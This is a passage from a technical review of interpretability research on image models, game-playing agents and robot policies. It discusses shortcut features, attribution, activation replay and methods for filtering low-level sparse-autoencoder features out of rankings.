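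DINOv2 stores other general properties of the image outside the patches, in four extra tokens called registers that correspond to no part of the picture. Hundreds of concepts are active only on registers, and on inspection these responded to lighting, motion blur, reflections, lens effects and artistic style. A heat map over the image can't display them because they have no location, and a ranking computed only from patches would leave them out. They wouldn't help explain why the model recognized a dog, but they would be an obvious place to start for sorting photographs by quality.

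A property such as lighting can also take up several places in a list, because an ordinary SAE has to divide a property with several dimensions among separate features. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, replaced single directions with small groups of directions and applied the method to DINOv3, the next model in the series. They found groups for lighting and for shadows, and most groups needed two to four dimensions. In a test on artificial data with known structure, the matching feature in an ordinary SAE recovered about 53 percent of the variance of each underlying property, while the groups recovered 93 to 97 percent.

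### The horse photographs and the texture test

Sometimes the low-level feature is what the researcher most needs to find, because it is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the task is about. Many researchers call reliance on such cues a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to understand questions. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was reading the questioners' facial expressions and could not answer when their faces were hidden.

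The best-known case in image recognition is a horse classifier that Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues examined in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). It was an older type of classifier, based on Fisher vectors, and recognized horses about as well as its competitors. The researchers used a method that gives each pixel a score, with the scores adding up to the classifier's output. For some horse photographs, the high scores were in the lower left corner, on a tag naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs in the dataset had such a tag. Removing the tag greatly weakened the classifier's output for "horse", and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the classification from "car" to "horse".

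The deep network in the same study relied on the horse and rider, and removing the tag had almost no effect on it, although people sometimes tell this story about deep networks. Its shortcut involved aeroplanes instead. The researchers had padded the images' borders to make them square, and the padding around aeroplanes was usually plain blue. The network used this padding as evidence for an aeroplane, and changing it strongly affected the output.

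Lapuschkin and colleagues found the padding by grouping the heat maps automatically, after nobody had noticed it while inspecting them class by class. The grouping also showed that the model used four strategies on the horse photographs, two of them based on the tag. A ranking averaged over all the horse photographs could have hidden the tag, because most of them had no tag.

The other standard example is texture. For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 percent of the time, while a ResNet50 chose the texture 77.9 percent of the time. When they trained the same type of network on photographs repainted in the styles of random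 paintings, which made texture useless as a cue, it chose the shape 81 percent of the time. The preference therefore came largely from the training data.

Texture can be enough to classify ordinary ImageNet photographs. A network that could only combine evidence from squares of 9 by 9 pixels had the right class among its top five guesses 70 percent of the time, compared with 92.9 percent for a normal ResNet50. On the repainted photographs, the restricted network reached only 10 percent, even after training on them.

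Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the mixed images spread the texture over the background as well as the object, and that the supposed texture often contained pieces of shape. Participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape. More generally, the cue a network follows when two cues conflict need not be the one it depends on when they agree. Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one kind of cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they cut images into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using a 3-by-3 grid for overall shape and a 6-by-6 grid for local shape.

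| Percent of normal accuracy left after disrupting | Overall shape | Local shape | Texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| MobileNetV3 | 80 | 22 | 76 | 86 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

The images were 224 pixels wide, so the coarse shuffle kept pieces of about 75 pixels intact and the fine one pieces of about 37. The basic ResNet50 handled the coarse shuffle but failed on the fine one, which suggests that it mostly needed structures between those sizes, such as parts of an object, which are larger than texture but smaller than the whole outline. CLIP's results were close to people's.

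The columns are not fully comparable, because the shuffle was a stronger intervention than the texture filter. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the fine shuffle left about 18 percent of an image's shape information, while the filter left about half of its texture. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces. When they removed two kinds of cue at once in further tests, accuracy was highest with only shape left, lower with only texture and close to zero with only colour. This supports their view that shape matters most.

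The order changed in other fields. Classifiers for medical images relied heavily on colour in most of the datasets tested, and classifiers for aerial and satellite images relied on texture. A colour feature at the top of a ranking could be a shortcut in a model that identifies vehicles but the correct evidence in one that examines stained tissue.

### Shortcuts in current models

Models that learn without class labels also rely on shortcuts. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) built a detector of COVID-19 in chest X-rays on a medical version of CLIP. The detector scored 88.6 percent overall, but on images from the more varied of its two sources, it wrongly reported the disease in 40 percent of healthy cases. The underlying model had treated X-rays of infected patients as similar because of text printed on them.

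The ordinary CLIP model likewise matched pictures of garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner. When Kauffmann and colleagues put the logo on every truck photograph, so that it no longer helped tell the types of truck apart, accuracy fell from 85.0 to 80.5 percent. Two other models, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, relied on the truck itself, but all three responded to people in photographs of fish and hardly at all to the fish. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these differences to the training tasks. Text in an image often helps CLIP find the right caption, so using it is sound in the original task but becomes a shortcut when someone reuses the model to sort trucks.

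Recent studies have also found shortcuts in transformers trained on ImageNet. Kang (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, removed one patch at a time and checked whether the patches that mattered to the prediction lay on the object. For certain classes, the predictions for many images depended strongly on something other than the object, often a watermark or an oddity in the background. This pattern held across several models. The "Elsewhere" concepts are a reason for caution in interpreting this result, since a patch outside the object may carry information about it.

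*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) automates the search by looking for features that a model relies on to recognise a class but that seldom occur with that class in unbiased data. In a standard vision transformer, it found graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds, both of which earlier researchers had found by inspection. Neither is as low-level as a watermark or a patch of blue, so a search limited to simple features could miss them.

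Some shortcuts rely on cues too faint for people to see. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studied the traces that cameras and JPEG compression leave in pixels. These traces correlate with image content surprisingly often. In a large set of captioned web images, for example, football pictures tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

Stojnić and colleagues tested whether a link between an image's class and its compression makes networks depend on compression. They assigned each ImageNet class its own compression setting, applied it to a chosen share of the class's images and gave the rest random settings. The larger the share, the more the trained networks depended on compression. Their accuracy fell on normal test images but rose on test images with the same link, so a test set with that link would have hidden the dependence. The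 networks also became more sensitive to traces that the researchers had not manipulated, including those of resizing and camera make.

The researchers measured this dependence by classifying each image by its nearest neighbours among labelled examples. In one condition, examples of the correct class had the same compression setting as the test image and all others had a different one. In the other, they reversed this. A model that ignored compression would be equally accurate in both, so the difference in accuracy shows how much the setting interferes with classification. Models trained on the larger version of ImageNet, where the natural link between compression and class is slightly stronger, showed more interference than those trained on the smaller one.

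Training with random blurring, colour changes and conversion to grey greatly reduced this sensitivity. However, the sensitivity is part of why some of these models are so good at telling generated images from photographs, so removing it would make them worse at that task. For that task, a ranking with compression traces at the top could accurately describe how the model works.

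## Screen position and workspace coordinates in game-playing agents and robot policies

For a model that acts, position is often part of the task. A game-playing agent has to respond to where the obstacles are, and a robot arm has to reach an object's location. A top-ranked position feature could reflect what the task requires, or it could be a shortcut that fails when something moves.

### Attribution in CoinRun

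The founding study of this kind, from 2020, examined an agent that plays CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past saws, enemies and pits to collect a coin at the end of a randomly generated level. The researchers trained a convolutional network by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) for about 2 billion steps. The network has no memory and sees one small image at a time, so the game paints two squares in the top left corner whose shades show the character's horizontal and vertical speed.

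The network outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each of nine actions, and a value, which estimates future reward. Because the coin is the only reward, the value is roughly the probability of finishing the level, reduced slightly for each step needed to get there.

The researchers used integrated gradients, with a baseline of zero, to estimate how much each part of a middle layer contributed to the value function. Scores are positive for things that raise the value estimate, such as a coin coming into view, and negative for things that lower it, such as a saw.

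The layer has 32 channels, each of which applies one pattern detector across the whole image. To get a shorter list, the researchers first reduced the layer's activations to 16 directions with non-negative matrix factorization, from the same family of methods that Fel and colleagues later applied to the ResNet50. They labelled each direction by looking at the image patches where it was most active. They labelled some as objects, such as coins, saws and the ends of platforms. Three of the 16 labels included an edge of the screen, and one of those also included the speed display.

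They then factorized the attributions into four directions, which responded to saws, coins, enemies moving left, and characters moving right. Of the first four directions from the activations, two responded to walls, one to the ends of platforms, and one to the speed display or the left edge of the screen. The researchers explain that attribution reflects whether a response matters as well as what causes it. But four directions leave out smaller contributions, so the agent may still have used the speed display.

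The label "coin" hid part of the network's response to the speed display. When the researchers searched for the strongest response at each screen position separately, the coin direction also responded to the horizontal speed square when it was white, which means the character is running right at full speed. One channel can carry both signals because coins never appear in the left half of the image and later layers can treat each position differently.

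Attribution was also highly concentrated. In one frame, which the researchers chose by hand, ten of the more than a thousand position-channel pairs held over 80 percent of the total absolute attribution. The researchers suggest that the agent recognizes objects from small arrangements of pixels, and one of its errors fits this explanation. A curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, raised the value from 95 to 98 percent for a single step, apparently because it resembled a coin.

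### Removing a direction from the agent

To test the labels, the researchers edited the network so that later layers could no longer read a chosen direction $v$. They multiplied the next layer's weights by

$$P = I - \frac{v v^{\top}}{\|v\|^2}$$

which removes the part of each activation vector that lies along $v$ and leaves the rest unchanged. They then ran each agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what it collided with when it failed.

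| Percent of levels failed because of | Saws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right | Several or other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Saw direction removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original agent, saws invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing the saw direction made collisions with saws about 34 times as common and hardly changed the other failures. Removing the direction for left-moving enemies also led to more collisions with right-moving ones, perhaps because enemies can turn around.

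This is good evidence that the agent used both directions for roughly what their labels describe. But the agent also detected saws in other ways, since removing the saw direction had only about 39 percent of the effect of making the saws invisible. The researchers edited only these two object directions, so the test does not show how much the agent depended on the speed display or the edges of the screen.

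### Misleading signs and the moved coin

Attribution did not always have the expected sign. In the example frame, the saw direction had a positive score at one position and a negative score right beside it. The researchers' best guess is that this happens when two things nearly always appear together. Suppose the value should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view, and the end always has both a coin and a long wall. The network could add 1 point for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both versions give the same value on every ordinary level, but the second gives the wall a negative attribution.

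The difference matters only when the coin is away from the wall. A coin in the middle of a level would raise the value by 1 point in the first version and by 3 in the second.

Other researchers later ran a behavioural test of this kind. They trained CoinRun agents with the coin always at the end of the level, then tested them with it elsewhere. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they usually ran to the end of the level, often passing the coin. Collecting the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward in training. Placing the coin randomly in a small share of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

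The original study also used levels that end with a coin, so its attributions to the coin are weak evidence that the agent would pursue a coin placed elsewhere. A feature that seems to represent an object may score highly because of where that object usually appears in the level.

### From 100 to 100,000 training levels

The CoinRun researchers suspected that they could interpret the agent only because its levels were random. Their diversity hypothesis is that interpretable features tend to arise if and only if the training data vary enough at the relevant level of abstraction. CoinRun varies the layout of objects but has only a handful of visual patterns. Consistent with the hypothesis, they found clear features for objects, while the lowest-level features seemed to be mostly memorized combinations of colours.

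To test the hypothesis, they trained two agents for each of seven different numbers of training levels. Two researchers independently judged eight features per agent. The table gives the averages.

| Training levels | New levels completed (%) | Features judged interpretable (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63 | 20 |
| 300 | 67 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 74 | 14 |
| 3,000 | 90 | 35 |
| 10,000 | 98 | 68 |
| 30,000 | 99 | 85 |
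| 100,000 | 99 | 84 |

The raters considered whether a feature focused consistently on the same objects and whether its attribution made sense (for example, background objects should not be relevant).

But the background probably was relevant to the agents trained on 100 levels. They completed nearly all of those levels, and one agent's value rose smoothly as a level went on, as if the network had memorized how many steps remained. A background shape that identifies the level would be very useful for estimating that number. A rater who marks a feature for that shape as uninterpretable is judging the agent's strategy rather than the feature's clarity.

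If all eight of an agent's features responded reliably to particular background shapes, the agent would score close to zero under the raters' rule, but 100 percent if raters judged only whether a person could predict when each feature is active. Some of the rise from 20 to 84 percent could therefore come from a change in what the agents rely on rather than in how easy their features are to understand. The raters gave one combined judgement, so the published figures can't separate the two.

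The ratings also had other problems. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one rater judged 52.5 percent of the features interpretable and the other 8.75 percent. The raters could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had been trained on from the smoothness of its value function, and they stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear. The researchers call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

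It is much safer to conclude only that agents trained on more levels rely more on the objects people expect to matter and do better on new levels. Researchers could test the original hypothesis by instead having raters predict each feature's activity on new frames. They could also remove a background direction from an agent trained on 100 levels and check whether the agent then fails those levels.

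### Robot policies that copy demonstrations

A robot policy is a network that turns camera images into movements. Many recent ones are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which also take a written instruction and build on models already trained on pictures and text. Many learn by imitation, learning to reproduce the movements in recorded demonstrations rather than to earn a reward. Such policies often have no value function, so researchers measure effects on the robot's movements or on how often it completes a task.

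Imitation learning creates the same ambiguity as always placing the coin at the end of the level. If the bowl is in the same place in every demonstration, reaching for the bowl and reaching for that place produce identical training data.

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, tried to tell these apart in five VLAs. In earlier tests on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, the VLA π0.5 succeeded in 92 to 98 percent of attempts with objects in their usual positions, but in only 8 to 38 percent after small changes to those positions.

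The researchers recorded a model's activations while it controlled a robot through one task. They then had it attempt a different task, replacing its activations with the recorded ones at every step. If the recorded activations represented a goal such as "pick up the cup", the robot might look for the cup in the new scene, but if they represented a movement, it would repeat that movement regardless of what was there.

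To score the result, they compared the direction of each new movement $a_t$ with the movement from the old task and the movement that the new task called for:

$$\Delta_t = \cos(a_t, a_t^{\text{old}}) - \cos(a_t, a_t^{\text{new}})$$

A positive value means the robot was following the old trajectory more closely. The main score excludes near-ties, where $\Delta_t$ is between −0.05 and 0.05.

π0.5 reproduced the old trajectory in 99.6 percent of 1,968 episodes. The results for the other models were weaker or depended more on how the researchers counted.

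| Model | Followed old task, near-ties excluded (%) | Near-ties included (%) | Completed new task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 2.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4 | 77.9 | 5.0 |
| X-VLA | 99.8 | 39.5 | 0.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0 | 6.7 (by hand velocity) | 0.0 |
| SmolVLA | 52.1 | 52.1 | 0.0 |

For X-VLA, 60 percent of the steps were near-ties, so the 99.8 percent figure covers only a minority of its movements. Comparing the velocity of the robot's hand instead, with ties included, gives 52.8 percent. The low figure for GR00T also uses hand velocity and is not directly comparable with its 57.0 percent. Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's resistance to the way it interleaves its language and movement layers. Their intervention on SmolVLA was also weaker, because it replaced only part of each layer's output.

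### What replaying activations can establish

The 99.6 percent figure is less surprising given that the researchers replaced the outputs of the last two of the 18 layers in the part of π0.5 that generates movements, after which very little computation remains. π0.5 builds each movement from random noise, and when the researchers also reused the noise from the old task, the output matched the old movement exactly.

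A policy that had correctly located the cup in the first scene would also repeat its old movement in this test, because its final layers would hold a movement towards the cup's old position. The result shows that the final layers represent a particular movement rather than a goal that the model can still adapt to the scene. It does not show that the policy originally chose the movement without using the cup's position.

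The controls rule out the possibility that any large disturbance makes the robot fall back on a familiar movement. With random activations of the same size, π0.5 followed the old task 45.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. But when the researchers shuffled the order of the recorded steps, it still followed the old task in 87 percent of episodes. A general drift in the old direction can therefore be enough for a high score, even without an exact replay.

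Grant and colleagues repeated the test on a physical arm, using a version of π0.5 that they had trained further on 335 demonstrations of seven tasks. When they told the arm to put a soft toy in a bowl while replaying activations from a block-stacking task, it reached for the blocks in all 26 trials. When they told it to stack blocks while replaying activations from the toy task, it carried out the toy task in 18 of 26 trials. In the other eight, it reached for the toy first but failed to grip it. The arm never switched tasks in 49 trials without replayed activations, and it switched once in 48 trials with random activations.

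They then moved the object used in the recorded task 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position and closed its gripper there, even when the spot was empty. When two blocks had swapped positions, the arm stacked them smoothly but in the wrong colour order.

The recorded activations were tied to a location, but with the ordinary instruction and no replayed activations, the same policy reached for the object in its new position.

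Tests without replay give better evidence that ordinary behaviour depends on position. In one simulated task, π0.5 failed on 25 starting layouts in a row, but succeeded on 23 and 20 of the 25 layouts in the neighbouring groups. Changing the object's name in the instruction had no significant effect on where the robot's hand ended up, but removing the instruction cut π0.5's success rate on one set of tasks from 91.0 to 31.6 percent. These results and the drop after small displacements suggest that π0.5 learned movements suited to particular layouts and often adapts them poorly.

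It is also uncertain whether those movements depend on absolute coordinates. In the simulator, π0.5 outputs changes in position, so a replayed sequence leads to the old place only if the arm starts from the same point. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the model might use coordinates relative to the scene. Shifting the whole simulated world would distinguish the two explanations, but they did not try it.

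### Why position is the main finding

Position in a sentence rarely explains why a language model chose one answer over another, but a robot's output is a movement to a place, so an explanation that left out position would miss most of what the robot did. It matters whether the robot gets that place from the current image or from the layout in the demonstrations, because that determines whether it can still pick up a bowl that someone has moved.

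A ranked list can't show by itself whether a feature represents an object or the object's usual location. Grant and colleagues point out that the two vary together in the training data, so a feature that seems to represent a bowl may represent the place where the bowl usually stands. Moving the bowl while keeping everything else the same would help distinguish them, since only a bowl feature should follow it.

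In one of their tests, features tied to movement also mattered more than those tied to concepts. When they removed features that a frequency-weighted score had linked to concepts such as an object or an action, π0.5 still succeeded in 93 percent of attempts. Removing the features that best predicted the arm's movement along each axis cut its success rate by 14 percentage points. The concept features might still be important as a group, because the model can represent a concept redundantly. Across the five models, removing a single feature had no effect in 28 to 92 percent of the concept-task combinations they tried.

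### Are most robot features memorized?

Robot policies that depend on particular layouts might also have features that respond only to particular layouts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) concluded that most features are of this kind. They call a feature memorized if it responds to one episode, scene or narrow variant of a task, and general if it responds to the same event, such as a grasp, across many episodes.

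They labelled 15 features of each kind by hand, leaving out ambiguous cases, and trained a classifier to sort the rest. Its inputs are four measures of a feature's activity:

- $c$, the share of episodes in which the feature is ever active
- $o$, how many times it switches on in an episode where it is active
- $a$, its average peak activity in those episodes
- $\ell$, how long it stays on each time, as a share of the episode

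For models trained on LIBERO, the probability that a feature is general is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}, \qquad s = -4.20 + 1.89\,o + 1.80\,c + 0.52\,a - 0.36\,\ell$$

Swann and colleagues trained a second classifier, with different weights, for DROID, a much more varied collection of real-robot demonstrations. They also applied the LIBERO classifier to OpenVLA, an older VLA.

| Model and data | Features | Classed as general | Classed as memorized (%) |
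|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 7,175 | 188 | 97.4 |
| π0.5, DROID | 6,649 | 719 | 89.2 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 9,389 | 42 | 99.6 |

Memorized features can still be interpretable. The researchers could interpret 95 (79 percent) of a random sample of 120 features, although a feature for a particular scene might well have failed under the CoinRun raters' rule.

Steering some general features had clear effects. One was normally active when the gripper was above an object, just before a grasp. Strengthening it made the robot hover over the object without picking it up. Another was active while the robot carried an object, and its activity rose as the robot neared the destination. Strengthening it made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, in one case pushing a basket out of the way. This second feature seems to be both general and about position.

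The LIBERO classifier rates an always-active feature as unlikely to be general. Suppose a position feature switches on at the start of every episode, stays on until the end and has a peak activity of 0.5. Then $o$, $c$ and $\ell$ are all 1, and the classifier gives the feature a 0.35 probability of being general, so it would probably count as memorized even though it is active in every episode. The DROID classifier gives it a probability of 0.61. On LIBERO, a feature that is briefly active once at the end of every episode would also fall just below 0.5.

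Swann and colleagues acknowledge that some features that look general appear only at the start or end of an episode, and that they have probably undercounted general features. They rely more on the comparison between datasets, which suggests that varied training data produce more general features, much as the CoinRun researchers had proposed. But each dataset has its own classifier, so part of the difference between datasets could come from the classifiers' weights. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) uses the same four measures and three others to sort features in other robot models.

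### The objection from averaging and naming

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) dispute this conclusion in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, arguing that it depends on two choices. Swann and colleagues averaged the activations of all the tokens at each moment into one vector before training their SAEs, and a person named each feature from the episodes where it was active, without testing the name on other episodes.

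Averaging can hide a signal that appears at only a few tokens. π0.5 processes about 790 tokens at each moment, nearly all of them patches of camera images. A signal of size 8 on the last word of the instruction shrinks to about 0.01 in the average, while a signal of size 1 on every image patch stays close to 1. An SAE trained on averages will therefore tend to find features for whole scenes, the kind most likely to look memorized. In language models, averaging over whole messages brought out general themes, but averaging over a camera image mostly captures what is in view.

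Ahmed and colleagues trained their SAEs on each token separately and listed possible feature names in advance. Some names described the state of the scene, such as a bowl in the gripper, and others described the next movement, such as moving down. A feature received a name if the description was true at least 90 percent of the time the feature was active (its precision) and the feature was active in at least 5 percent of the cases where the description was true (its recall). The name counted only if it passed again on new episodes, with at least 50 activations spread over at least five episodes and no more than half from any one episode.

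In OpenVLA, 15 to 31 movement features and 13 to 28 state features per dictionary kept their names when objects started in new positions. The same naming rule produced no names that carried over to the new positions when applied to individual neurons or to an untrained copy of the model.

These numbers challenge the original finding less than the disagreement suggests. Each OpenVLA dictionary has 16,384 features, of which at most 59, or less than 0.4 percent, were named. Swann and colleagues classed 0.45 percent of OpenVLA's features as general. The result doesn't show that most features are general, though an unnamed feature isn't necessarily memorized, since it might respond to something missing from the list of names.

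The gap may be wider for π0.5. To detect failures, Ahmed and colleagues used 4,425 named features from three layers in each of the model's two parts. If each layer had a single dictionary, that is about 12 percent of the features, compared with 2.6 percent classed as general on LIBERO. But the 4,425 may include features whose names failed on new episodes, and they tested π0.5 on new arrangements of familiar tasks, not new tasks.

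The two studies also define a general feature differently. Suppose a feature is active for every grasp in one of nine equally common tasks and never in the other eight. It covers about 11 percent of all grasps, so it could be labeled "grasp" and keep that label when objects start in new positions. But it is active in only 11 percent of episodes, so the LIBERO classifier would almost certainly label it memorized. Both labels would be correct, because the feature reliably indicates a grasp but only in one task.

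It is also unclear how much averaging contributed. Ahmed and colleagues did not test their method with an averaged SAE, and their dictionaries were four times as large, relative to layer size, as the main ones in the earlier study. When Swann and colleagues tried SAEs that kept the words separate and averaged only within each camera image, they found the features promising but generally less interpretable.

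Grant and colleagues provide indirect evidence that averaging loses something π0.5 needs. When they replaced activations in its movement layers with an SAE's reconstruction, the robot succeeded in 81 percent of attempts with separate tokens but only 3 percent with averaged ones, even though the averaged SAE explained over 95 percent of the variance in its own input. But the averaged SAE gives every token the same reconstruction, which would harm performance even if its features were perfectly general. A much more direct test would train both kinds of SAE on the same activations, with dictionaries of the same size, and apply both definitions to each.

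Ahmed and colleagues have stronger evidence that their named features affect behaviour. They fixed single OpenVLA features at a high value while the robot attempted a task not used to train the SAE. For 12 of 14 movement descriptions, the share of steps in the named direction rose from 0–25 percent to 92–100 percent. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

On π0.5, the same intervention moved the arm along the named axis but in the opposite direction. Fixing the feature for movement in the positive $x$ direction at a high value cut the share of steps in that direction from 36 to 6 percent. Classifiers trained directly on the movement labels also found directions with the wrong sign, so the cause is probably how π0.5 represents its movements, not the SAE. Although the feature reliably predicts the movement it is named for, anyone who relied on that name to steer the arm would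 send it the wrong way.

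## Removing low-level features from a ranking

Position features can be the main finding in a study of a robot policy, but a researcher who asks why a chatbot flattered someone may want to remove them. A filter removes features based on their own properties, without comparing their scores for different outputs. It can use how often a feature is active, what it responds to, whether it follows position, or a person's opinion of it.

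### Density cut-offs

A density cut-off removes every feature whose activation density in some reference text is above a threshold, such as 10 percent. It needs little computation and no labels. But it keeps rare low-level features, such as the one for "coff", and removes common features that carry meaning, such as those that follow the current topic.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* shows more clearly what a cut-off can lose. The researchers collected text in 15 languages, searched about two million features of Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta, and found 540 that were specific to one language. A feature counted as specific if it was active on more than 10 percent of tokens and in at least 98 percent of examples in that language, and was less than half as frequent in each of the others.

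A 10 percent cut-off measured on Korean text would remove every Korean feature found in the search. Because 10 percent was a condition of the search, the result doesn't show how many language features are that common. Suppressing a language's features made the model worse at predicting text in that language, with much less effect on most other languages. Strengthening them often made the model write in that language, although stronger steering also produced more incoherent text. Someone asking why a model replied in Korean would therefore want these features on the list.

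A density cut-off measured on mixed-language text might keep features that are specific to one language. For example, a feature that is active on 30 percent of Korean tokens and never in other languages has a density of only 2 percent in an equal mixture of 15 languages.

The labels do not necessarily justify keeping these features in the ranking. The researchers interpret two of the Korean features as being about King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet, yet both are active in at least 98 percent of the Korean examples. These labels can describe only the features' strongest activations. On average, a feature was active in 85 percent of the cases where its label predicted activity, but the label predicted only 64 percent of the cases where the feature was active.

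### Rewarding frequency instead

Grant and colleagues used frequency in the opposite way when they looked for features that represent concepts in robot policies. They scored each feature $f$ by

$$\text{score}_f = d_f \times \text{freq}_f$$

Here $d_f$ is the effect size, which is the difference between the feature's average activity in episodes with and without the concept, divided by the standard deviation. The second term is the share of samples in which the feature is among the 64 most active.

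The SAEs that Grant and colleagues used keep only the top 64 features on each sample and set the rest to zero, so ablating a feature has no effect on samples where it is already zero. A feature can have high average activity and still be zero on many samples. Weighting by frequency therefore favours features whose ablation can have an effect on more samples. But it also moves general-purpose features up the ranking. When Grant and colleagues ablated the features they had found, some turned out to represent general movements with no clear link to a concept.

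The invented numbers below show how the two rules can give different results. The first two features are candidate explanations for how a robot represents a mug, which appears in 5 percent of samples. The other two are candidate explanations for why a chatbot replied in Korean.

| Feature | Effect size | Active on | Effect size × frequency | 10% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 5 | 5% | 0.25 | keeps |
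| Gripper closing | 0.5 | 80% | 0.40 | removes |
| Korean text | 3 | 40% | 1.20 | removes |
| Seoul | 1 | 1% | 0.01 | keeps |

In the mug example, the cut-off picks the better feature, while frequency weighting picks one that hardly differs between tasks with and without a mug. In the Korean reply example, frequency weighting picks the better feature, and the cut-off leaves only the Seoul feature. Ranking by effect size alone would have picked the better feature in both examples. Another fix is to measure frequency only in samples that contain the concept. If the mug feature is active in nearly all samples with a mug, its score rises to almost 5.

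### Surface patterns and concepts

A filter can also use what a feature responds to. One rule-based version is the token-insertion test described earlier for candidate reasoning features.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, used a language model as the judge. They sampled 1,000 features at random from each of several dictionaries for a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters. For each feature, the judge read ten passages from different documents where the feature was strongly active, without knowing which SAE it came from, and assigned one of three levels:

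- Level 0 means that no reusable rule covers at least six of the passages.
- Level 1 means that one surface rule explains at least eight by itself. Surface rules include exact tokens, fixed phrases, names, punctuation, markup and local syntax.
- Level 2 means that one coherent concept or function is the best explanation for at least six.

A feature passed only if it reached level 2 and no surface rule fully explained it. In an ordinary SAE trained on single tokens, 17.2 percent of features passed, compared with 34.8 percent in an SAE trained on activations averaged over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. With 1,000 features per dictionary, sampling error is about 2 or 3 percentage points, so the difference is too large to be due to chance.

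The 83 percent of the ordinary SAE's features that failed may not all be low-level, because a feature also fails if the judge finds no pattern at all. The pass rate could also be quite different among top-ranked features, because the sample was random and a ranking favours features that are common or influential.

Wang and colleagues used these criteria to compare dictionaries. If the criteria were used to filter a ranking, they would keep features with a recognizable general meaning but remove some that matter. A detector for the name "Texas" would fail, even if it helped the model answer a question about the capital of Texas. A feature for plural subjects might fail as local syntax, although a study of grammar would need to find it. The levels also leave a gap, since a surface rule that explains six or seven passages explains too many for level 0 and too few for level 1.

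A more demanding test is to change the text. Wang and colleagues give the example of "wait", which can signal that someone is reconsidering a plan but can also just ask a visitor to stay by the entrance. They selected one feature per dictionary for each of five kinds of reasoning, including backtracking (revising an earlier choice). A language model then rewrote held-out passages, once to remove the usual cue words but keep the reasoning, and once to remove the reasoning but keep cue words.

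The backtracking feature from the chunk-level SAE detected 66 percent of the passages without cue words, while the backtracking features from the two token-level SAEs detected less than 5 percent. This comparison particularly disadvantaged the token-level SAEs, because the rewriting removed words known to activate their features. On the original passages, one of the token-level SAEs had the highest average recall across the five kinds of reasoning. A researcher could still use the same kind of rewriting to check whether a single feature is just a word detector before dropping it.

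### Correlation with position

Researchers could also filter a ranking with the rank-correlation test that Sun and colleagues used to find position features, removing every feature beyond the 0.4 threshold. This filter would keep every feature whose value does not rise or fall steadily enough with distance.

Filtering by correlation with position would miss many position features. Suppose a feature is fully active on the first five tokens of a 128-token text and off everywhere else. It depends entirely on position, but its correlation with distance from the start is only −0.34. A similar feature for five tokens in the middle has a correlation of about zero.

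The filter also removes features that correlate with position only because they track something else that changes over the course of a text. In a collection of scientific papers, a feature for experimental results might be off in the first half of each paper and active throughout the second, which would give it a correlation of 0.87 with distance from the start. Adding unrelated text before each paper would help distinguish this feature from a true position feature, because only the results feature would move with the results.

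### Hiding a feature and ablating it

The remaining option is to read the list and drop whatever seems irrelevant, as Arora and colleagues did with their 12 recurring neurons. The reader looks at each feature's label, the passages where it is most active and sometimes the words it promotes, and keeps the features that seem relevant to the question. Two readers may disagree. The model still uses the dropped features, so nothing in the procedure reveals a mistake.

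Ablating the rejected features, as well as removing them from the ranking, tests the reader's judgement. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) did this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* with a method called SHIFT. Using biographies from a public dataset, they trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender.

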